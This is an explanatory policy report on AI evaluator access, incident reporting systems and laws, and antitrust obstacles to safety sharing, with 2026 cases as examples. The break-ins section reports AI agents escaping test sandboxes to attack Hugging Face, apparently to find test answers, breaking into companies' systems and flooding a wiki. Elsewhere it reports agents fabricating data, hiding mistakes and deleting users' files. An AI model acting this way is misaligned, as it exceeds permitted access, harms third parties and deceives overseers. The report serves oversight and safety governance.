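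OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with four groups of assessors listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for the two other groups at OpenAI differ considerably.

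| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in agreed categories, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access to selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
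| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | It can publish nothing about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request other removals |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential.

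METR's first results from inside Anthropic show both the value of such access and its limits. Anthropic had concluded that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The terms of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), allowed Anthropic to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

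In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers could also use the evidence to judge their own risks, so removing it keeps safety lessons from them as well as commercial secrets.

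METR can still bring its methods to OpenAI. If it has learned at Anthropic that a certain kind of test is easy to misread, it can design a better one without revealing anything about Claude. Transluce can also use some of its own tests at OpenAI and could run them again at another company. But an evaluator that finds a gap in Anthropic's monitoring may not be free to tell OpenAI to check for the same gap if describing it depends on confidential details.

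Removing company names from a report doesn't always hide which companies it describes. Suppose an evaluator works with four companies and reports that three have the same gap. The fourth company knows it doesn't have the gap, so it can work out which three do. The evaluator could avoid this by publishing the test for the gap without saying how many companies failed it.

Evaluators' reports can also be hard to compare. METR's first assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI cover different subjects, and Transluce will see only the records OpenAI agrees to show it. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could at least tell whether one company received a more favorable report because its systems were safer or because its evaluator saw less of them.

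Anthropic intends to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments could also require companies to let evaluators pass on urgent warnings. An evaluator that found a serious gap at one company would give that company a few days to fix it and to ask the evaluator to leave out particular details, then tell the other companies what to test for.

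## Whether separate incident databases lose lessons

An evaluator who finds a gap in one AI company's monitoring may not be allowed to tell another company. Other companies can learn the same lesson from an incident record if someone files one and the people who need it can find it. Neither happened reliably in 2026, when AI agents under test at several companies broke into other organisations' systems.

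### Who reports, and what counts

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes with AI. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide what to accept. The OECD's monitor relies on software that searches the news. In 2024, MITRE, which runs the CVE list, added a more private scheme for security incidents.

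| Record | Who supplies cases | What counts | Who classifies them | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harms and near-harms from AI | Human editors | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | News organisations, indirectly | Harms ("incidents") and plausible future harms ("hazards") | An AI system | Everyone |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Organisations that report an incident | Security incidents involving AI | MITRE | Participants, with names removed |

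The OECD's software finds incidents through news coverage, so it will miss an attack on a bank's chatbot if the bank reports it to MITRE but the press never covers it. The public databases also tend to contain little about causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) points out that they often lack the information needed to learn from an accident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and such groups rarely see a developer's logs.

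The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, such as the type of harm and who suffered it. If several databases used it, researchers could combine their entries more easily. They would still have to agree on what to count. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) labels that case an incident because users lost data. If the model had tried to delete the files and failed, the case would presumably be labeled a hazard under the same rule, although an engineer would want to fix the fault either way.

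Databases can also differ in what they count as one incident. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four to one outside partner's configuration mistake. A database would have four entries if it counted break-ins, but only one if it counted causes. An insurer would find the database of break-ins more useful, while someone designing a safer test would get more from the database of causes.

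Overlap causes a similar problem. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 incidents appear in both. Together they cover 80 incidents, but a researcher who cannot match the entries will count 110, which is 38% too many. A shared number for each incident, like a CVE number, would prevent this.

Duplicate reports are still worth keeping. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that official systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. Closing their channel would have reduced paperwork but lost information about roughly one collision in seven.

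### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and put them in a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face stopped it days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

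On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of the partner's mistake. Anthropic found the cases by searching old transcripts and urged other developers to do the same.

| Date in 2026 | Event or disclosure |
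|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents fill a dormant German wiki with posts |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests |
| August | Meta confirms that one of its models entered a company's systems |
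| 4 September | Outside researchers reveal the wiki episode |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in |
| September | Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more cases of misbehaviour |

In the British case, unlike Anthropic's four, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

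A victim, a government tester, outside researchers and the developers themselves revealed these cases, and none of them could have supplied the whole list alone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

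Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. A wider search of 481 million found no others. Members of an exchange can't share incidents they haven't noticed, so a common method for searching transcripts might be as useful as a common database.

### What the law required

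California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

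Legislators amended the bill so that some types of incident count only if they "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. This keeps trivial reports away from a small office, but it also excludes most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents did major harm and 82% did none. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a law that counts only major harm will miss more than 99% of incidents, most of them near misses.

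Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed the code, but that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into its categories.

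The table applies three sets of rules to three cases. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the rules, not official decisions. The last column uses the draft rules of the Findings Exchange, the incident-sharing scheme proposed in August.

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU code | Findings Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Not reportable | OpenAI notified the authorities | Reportable |
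| Posts on the German wiki | Not reportable | No clear category | Unclear, since wikis invite edits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' files | Probably not, unless someone was hurt | Probably only if the damage was serious | Probably not, since users had given the model access |

New York may cover more incidents. When San Francisco Public Press compared the two states' bills, New York's included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had yet been hurt. An escape from a test environment might well qualify.

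The public knows very little about what companies have reported under these laws. It knows of OpenAI's notice to the EU from GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Reports under the EU code go to regulators, and the code does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first annual summary of incidents, which will not name companies, is not due until 2027.

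Developers' own rules for reporting incidents are also recent. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on external reporting. In September, the company added a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company at the same time disclosed cases in which agents had made up data, hidden mistakes and put files on the public internet without permission. If every developer writes its own framework, readers will again have to work out whether two companies mean the same thing by "incident".

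### How the Findings Exchange would work

The Findings Exchange would replace some of these one-company accounts with a common process. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of these companies was the victim of OpenAI's models. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which started on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, when it published the draft. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

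Suppose a member's AI agent gets into a hospital's computers during a test. The member first preserves the evidence, including the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. The member warns the hospital as soon as possible. If it has credible evidence that customers' data was exposed, it has 72 hours to tell those customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The member must send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, even if the agent believed the hospital was simulated. Under the draft quoted by Axios, such a belief "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it". Members would also have to report certain near misses.

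The exchange would then compare the report with others. Its analysts would examine the safeguards, the test environment, the monitoring and the people in charge, as well as the model. If three members had relied on the same faulty setting, the exchange could tell all members to check it without naming the three. The reporting member would normally publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security or legal reasons prevented it, and describe its repairs within 90 days.

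The last step turns recurring failures into guidance, which the Linux Foundation suggests could include reusable tests, detection rules and safe configurations. A developer could run such a test on its own systems the same day, which is much more useful than reading that another company had an accident.

The draft covers only security incidents involving AI agents, so it would exclude a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. It also does not bind companies that do not join. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still invited comments on the draft in September, and the exchange does not appear to have begun taking reports by early December 2026.

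### What an earlier report could have prevented

Faster reporting after the attack on Hugging Face would have gained only a few days. The attack ended on Monday 13 July, so a report within four business days would have arrived by Friday 17 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did so on 21 July.

The wiki episode took place in May, about two months before the attack, so it offered a much longer warning. If OpenAI had reported it then, other developers would have learned that agents were using outside websites in ways their developer had not intended. They could have checked whether their own supposedly isolated tests had internet access. A check made before the break-ins might have exposed the mistake at Anthropic's testing partner.

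OpenAI had less to learn from a shared report about its own agents. It acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, so it already had at least part of the warning. An exchange could have helped OpenAI only if outside analysts had seen the danger more clearly than it did, or had pressed it to act. The draft's promised update on repairs would give analysts some basis for pressing OpenAI, but the 90-day period for that update, counted from May, would have run into August.

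OpenAI's July disclosure probably came too late to prevent Anthropic's cases, but it may well have helped to uncover them. Anthropic published the results of its transcript review nine days later and referred to OpenAI's announcement near the start. Meta's and Google's disclosures followed. Those companies did not need a common database to learn that they should look for the problem, because a public announcement alerted them to it more quickly than a confidential report to an exchange they had not joined would have.

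A confidential report would have helped more than a public database entry in the case of the testing partner. If the partner also ran tests for other developers, the exchange could have warned them directly. Operators of a public database might hesitate to name a small supplier before anyone had established the facts, and the other developers could not have learned about their own exposure from an entry filed only under "Anthropic".

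### Why aviation's system worked and rail's did not

The Findings Exchange is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975, some of which revealed hazards no other source had captured.

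The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's reporting scheme and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it did little good. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement, but a railway worker can use the rail scheme only if the employer has joined. The Findings Exchange would also depend on companies joining. It could reduce that dependence by accepting reports from individual engineers, although many would need protection from their employers' confidentiality rules.

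AI differs from aviation in other ways. Wei and Heim doubt that developers who compete over technical secrets will volunteer the details that make a report useful. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. Removing names protects a pilot better than it protects an AI developer, because thousands of pilots might have misread the same signal, but very few companies could have had a model that attacked Hugging Face.

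NASA's system combines confidentiality with public access by publishing what happened without identifying who made the mistake. When readers could easily identify the developer, an exchange might publish only the test that would have caught the problem and keep the story behind it confidential for longer.

People may also want to know whether a company ignored warnings, and a system designed to avoid assigning blame is poorly suited to answering that question. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, but agreed to cover only 18 days and not to assess how well the company had responded. Other developers learned a good deal about the agents' behaviour from the investigation, but it did not establish what OpenAI knew and when.

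In the nine industries Wei and Heim compare, which also include nuclear power, medicines and dams, incident reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability. Companies write guarded reports when they expect a fine, but an agency can't enforce much if it promises never to punish them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability. GovAI also proposes compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those during training or testing.

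### The fear of being sued

McGregor blames liability for much of companies' silence. Someone seeking damages usually has to prove harm, and courts can order a company to hand over its incident records, which describe harm in the company's own words. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Lawyers who followed that case may reasonably tell engineers to write less down.

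Suppose a detailed account of an accident would save each of five developers $1 million by helping them avoid a repeat, but would add $2 million to the expected legal costs of the developer that wrote it. Together the five would gain $3 million, but the developer that wrote the account would lose $1 million, so it has reason not to write it. If the law kept the account out of court and cut the added legal costs to $500,000, that developer would gain $500,000 and could share the account.

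In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The Findings Exchange offers no such protection, and its supporters are relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing. AI companies face real legal risk. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and California sued the company in November.

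Fear of legal consequences can also make companies more careful. When American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data even when the thieves also took the key, and complaints about breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. A good rule would protect the written account of an accident but let victims sue over the accident using other evidence. It would also stop companies from putting embarrassing documents in a report merely to hide them from a court.

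### One accident, many forms

A developer whose agents broke into a hospital could have to report the incident to several authorities as well as to an exchange. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

| Channel | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | |
| Findings Exchange, as drafted | Four business days | Public account within 30 days, repairs within 90 |
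| EU code, for a serious cyber breach | Five days | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it |
| California, if the incident qualifies | 15 days | |

Filling in four forms during an emergency takes time from the people trying to contain it. Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 federal cybersecurity reporting requirements, spread over 22 agencies and sometimes duplicating one another. Extra paperwork discourages reporting, and the resulting records are hard to combine.

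The US Coast Guard's National Response Center uses a simpler system for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies. It takes one call and passes the details to whichever agencies need them. An AI version could accept a short notice by the earliest legal deadline, give the incident a number, and let each authority ask for what its own law requires. The developer would later add causes and repairs to the same record.

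CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a similar "federated" plan in 2024, under which governments, companies and non-profits would keep their own databases but use a common standard. Outside researchers also need such a standard. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many people who discover a flaw tell only one developer or nobody, and it offers a standard form for reporting flaws.

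A single incident form would probably fail because security teams and consumer safety officials need different facts. After a break-in, security teams need a report that identifies the weakness, and they have to control who learns about it before it is fixed. A report on harmful medical advice has to describe the patient's injury. An article on the OECD's website therefore suggests either adding optional security fields to the common framework or clearly marking security incidents and handling them in parallel.

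McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing is already familiar, and to label the collection "security incidents" so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as hazards, failures and security incidents, and create a path to federal reporting. Some cases will be borderline even under an agreed definition. A common incident number across all databases would at least let a researcher see, for example, that California had rejected a case that the EU had accepted and the developer had classified differently.

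## Whether antitrust law prevents sharing

Developers and database operators can use a common incident number only if they agree on one, and some of those developers are competitors. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and AI companies have complained for years that it discourages them from working together on safety. In practice, it restricts sharing information and tools much less than it restricts agreeing on which products to sell or when to release them.

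### Two tests for agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts read this as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests.

Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal per se. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output will normally lose without the court asking whether their agreement did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement does substantial harm. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced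 the same benefit.

Suppose five AI companies agree to tell one another about new jailbreaks within a day. A plaintiff would struggle to show any harm, because each company still sets its own prices and release dates. If the companies also agreed that none would tell customers about a jailbreak until all five consented, customers would find it harder to compare the companies' models. The companies could argue that early publicity helps attackers, but the plaintiff could answer that a 30-day delay would protect customers just as well.

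Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that acts alone can't violate it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue over an illegal agreement. Private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses, and they can collect the whole sum from any one of the defendants. An agreement that cost customers $100 million could therefore cost a single company $300 million.

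### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty work and dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that the rule of reason did not allow the society to argue that competition itself was harmful.

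AI companies that agreed to slow down would probably argue, similarly, that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe, but they could lose an antitrust case even if that is true.

Safety can still count in antitrust analysis when it makes a product better for its buyers. A bank benefits if its supplier's model is harder to hijack, so companies that develop a security test together can argue that the test benefits competition. Courts are less willing to count benefits to people outside the market, such as potential victims of a biological weapon who have never bought an AI product. The legal argument for cooperation is therefore weakest for harms that fall mostly on people outside the market, which are also the harms that companies have the least commercial reason to prevent.

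### When competitors write the standard

Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Its design included a time delay. An executive at the leading maker of such devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose safety code many states had written into law. He and the committee's chairman arranged for his company to ask the society about time delays, and the chairman drafted the society's answer. The company's salesmen then used that answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society had not approved the scheme.

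*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its influential electrical code. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against their competitor's product, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected political lobbying.

Both groups could claim to be protecting the public from dangerous products. An AI standards body could face the same problem if a Google employee on its testing committee interpreted a rule in a way that disqualified a start-up's model. The court in *Allied Tube* accepted that safety standards can help competition if fair procedures stop members from shaping them to suit their own interests. Open membership, published reasons for decisions and an independent appeals process would reduce the proposed Standards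 Authority's legal risk and address some of its critics' objections.

### Five acts, from least to most risky

No court has yet decided how section 1 applies to AI safety tools. The table gives the most likely treatment of five things developers might do.

| Act | Likely test | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a format | None if one company acts alone, otherwise the rule of reason | Designing the format to shut out a rival |
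| Sharing attack indicators | Rule of reason | Revealing prices, customers or product plans |
| Using a common classifier | None if each company chooses it alone, otherwise the rule of reason | Promising not to offer anything better |
| Jointly refusing uncertified products | Possibly per se, depending on the group's power | Denying a rival something it needs to compete |
| Jointly delaying releases | Probably per se | The agreement to delay |

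Anthropic can publish its severity scale for jailbreaks without anyone's permission, and OpenAI can choose whether to adopt it. Companies that write a format together need to take more care, but a plaintiff would have little basis for challenging a format that anyone can use.

Attack indicators are also fairly safe to share, because the internet address of an attacker's server doesn't reveal a company's prices. Counts of customers' prompts need more care, because if OpenAI told Anthropic how many prompts each business customer sent, Anthropic would learn which customers to pursue. A coordinator could avoid this by adding up the companies' counts and returning only the total. Companies should also decide separately whether to ban an account, because a promise to ban anyone another developer had banned could amount to a boycott.

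A company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard has only chosen a tool. But if competitors all promised to use it, they could harm firms that sell other classifiers. If they also agreed on the threshold for blocking requests, customers could no longer switch to a company that refused fewer harmless ones.

In the 1950s, American car makers agreed to share research and patents on equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay installing the equipment, since no company had to worry that a rival would install it first. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers with a common classifier could avoid the same accusation by leaving every company free to improve its own copy and advertise the result.

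A joint refusal to deal with uncertified products is much riskier. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies had refused to supply gas for its heaters because the heaters lacked a trade association's seal of approval. It said the association's tests were unfair and influenced by the manufacturer's competitors. The Supreme Court treated this as a possible per se violation. In 1985, the court narrowed the per se rule for boycotts, which now applies mainly when the group has market power or controls something its rivals need. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might meet that condition if they agreed to host only certified models on their cloud services. Each company could still independently require a certificate.

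A joint delay is the riskiest of the five because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. Felstead discusses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer then tells its competitors, who pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. Section 1 raises little difficulty if each company truly decides for itself whether to pause, but it raises more if a contract requires them all to do so.

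Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to output restrictions. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court did so because sports leagues cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. AI companies would have trouble making that argument, since they have been putting out models for years without agreeing on release dates.

Even an agreement to delay releases briefly could raise antitrust concerns. Just Security gives the example of several companies that want to let the US government test their models for longer than the 30 days in its voluntary scheme. Each might fear losing sales if it waited alone, but agreeing to wait together could look like an output restriction.

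### How much the law deters sharing

The most direct evidence is Chris Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation. This is fairly persuasive because the members have a commercial reason to stop distillation, so a lack of interest can't fully explain why they didn't discuss it. But Meserole runs the Forum, whose members would benefit from an antitrust exemption, and evidence about distillation may not apply to other subjects.

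Just Security also reports that employees at leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust fears in private discussions. The law can prevent useful sharing even when the lawyers eventually approve it, because a legal review can take longer than a jailbreak takes to spread. Start-ups have less money for such reviews.

Competitors now have less official guidance on collaborating with each other. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the general guidelines they had used since 2000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, notes that the agencies criticised the old guidelines for failing to deal with technologies such as AI but offered no replacement. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should write new guidelines. By August,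 they had not issued any on AI safety.

The timing suggests that the withdrawal of the old guidelines was not the deciding factor in whether developers share safety information. Anthropic was already asking for clearer guidance in June 2023, while the guidelines were still in force, and the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the withdrawal. The agencies also kept their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, though the Competitive Enterprise Institute doubts that it adequately covers jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models.

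OpenAI and Anthropic went on to test each other's models that summer. Felstead suggests that legal fears may explain why they tested only released models. They may instead have wanted to keep their unreleased models away from a competitor.

Commercial secrecy also explains some failures to disclose better than antitrust law does. Antitrust law would not have stopped OpenAI from announcing in May 2026 that its agents had filled a German wiki with posts, because a company that publishes its own mistake isn't making an agreement with anyone. It also doesn't explain why the Forum has published so little about its results, since figures on shared jailbreaks needn't reveal anyone's prices or plans. Antitrust law is a better excuse when information is too dangerous to publish, since companies then have to exchange it privately.

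A small legal risk can deter a company from sharing when the possible damages are large. Suppose sending a warning would save a company $100,000, perhaps because others would send useful warnings in return. If its lawyers see a one-in-1,000 chance of a $300 million judgment, the expected legal cost is $300,000, so it makes financial sense to stay silent. If official guidance cut the chance to one in 10,000, the expected cost would fall to $30,000, and sending the warning would make sense. But a company that expects nothing in return has no financial reason to send the warning, even if the legal risk is zero.

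### The 2026 exemption bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 to reduce that legal risk. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Schiff's office, argues that developers are the first to see distillation attacks but that legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk that companies could work on together. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

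| Risk the bill covers | Example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that threatens national security | A state-directed laboratory distils an American model |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak produces instructions for making a virus more contagious |
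| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | An agent shuts down part of a power grid |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or turn it off | An agent disables the software that monitors it |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that could lead to one of the dangers above | An automated research system removes safeguards from its successor |
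| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that could lead to one of these dangers or that benefits one of the four countries | A flaw lets spies copy a model's weights |

For these risks, companies could exchange information and "assistance", which includes software, data and staff. The bill would probably cover a shared classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons, but not one that detects bullying or financial fraud. It would therefore leave much everyday safety work under existing law.

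Under the bill, companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay a product.

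The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes only an insubstantial part in the action. This could be hard to prove for work on distillation, because stopping a foreign developer from copying a model also protects a company's revenue. The defence would make a company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but wouldn't necessarily prevent one.

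Companies that receive information would need internal controls to stop employees from using it for other purposes. For example, an engineer who learned about a rival's unreleased model while testing a jailbreak should not be able to pass the details to the sales team.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed to meet these conditions. A court could also stop one that met them but was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For instance, American companies might agree to hold back models that are good at finding software flaws. If criminals could get a similar foreign model, the delay would deprive defenders of a useful tool and do little to hinder attackers.

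The section on information and assistance expressly does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but this limit does not cover agreements that delay or restrict AI. Cloud companies that jointly refused to host an uncertified model might therefore argue that they were limiting its "use" or "deployment". Congress could prevent that argument by applying the ban on boycotts to those agreements too.

According to a *Just Security* article, the safeguards would make abuse highly unlikely. The article was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The bill also has support from people who want more public control over AI. Lori Trahan, the main sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, is among the sponsors of the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and Schiff also sponsors the MONITOR Act.

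Supporters tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but the attempt failed. In late August, FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no action on the House bill since it went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

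### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They want to represent subscribers across the country.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the alleged agreement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide limits on the pace of AI progress. Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support that day. The plaintiffs say that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed a statement in July about the pressure not to slow down alone, and that company representatives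 had been meeting since.

Publicly agreeing with an essay is weak evidence of a contract. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors cannot sustain a lawsuit unless the facts plausibly suggest an agreement. But an agreement can be informal. In a 1939 case about cinemas, the court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each gone along with the same proposal, knowing that the others' cooperation was part of the plan. Whether the AI companies made an agreement therefore depends in large part on what they did after 12 September and what their representatives had discussed beforehand.

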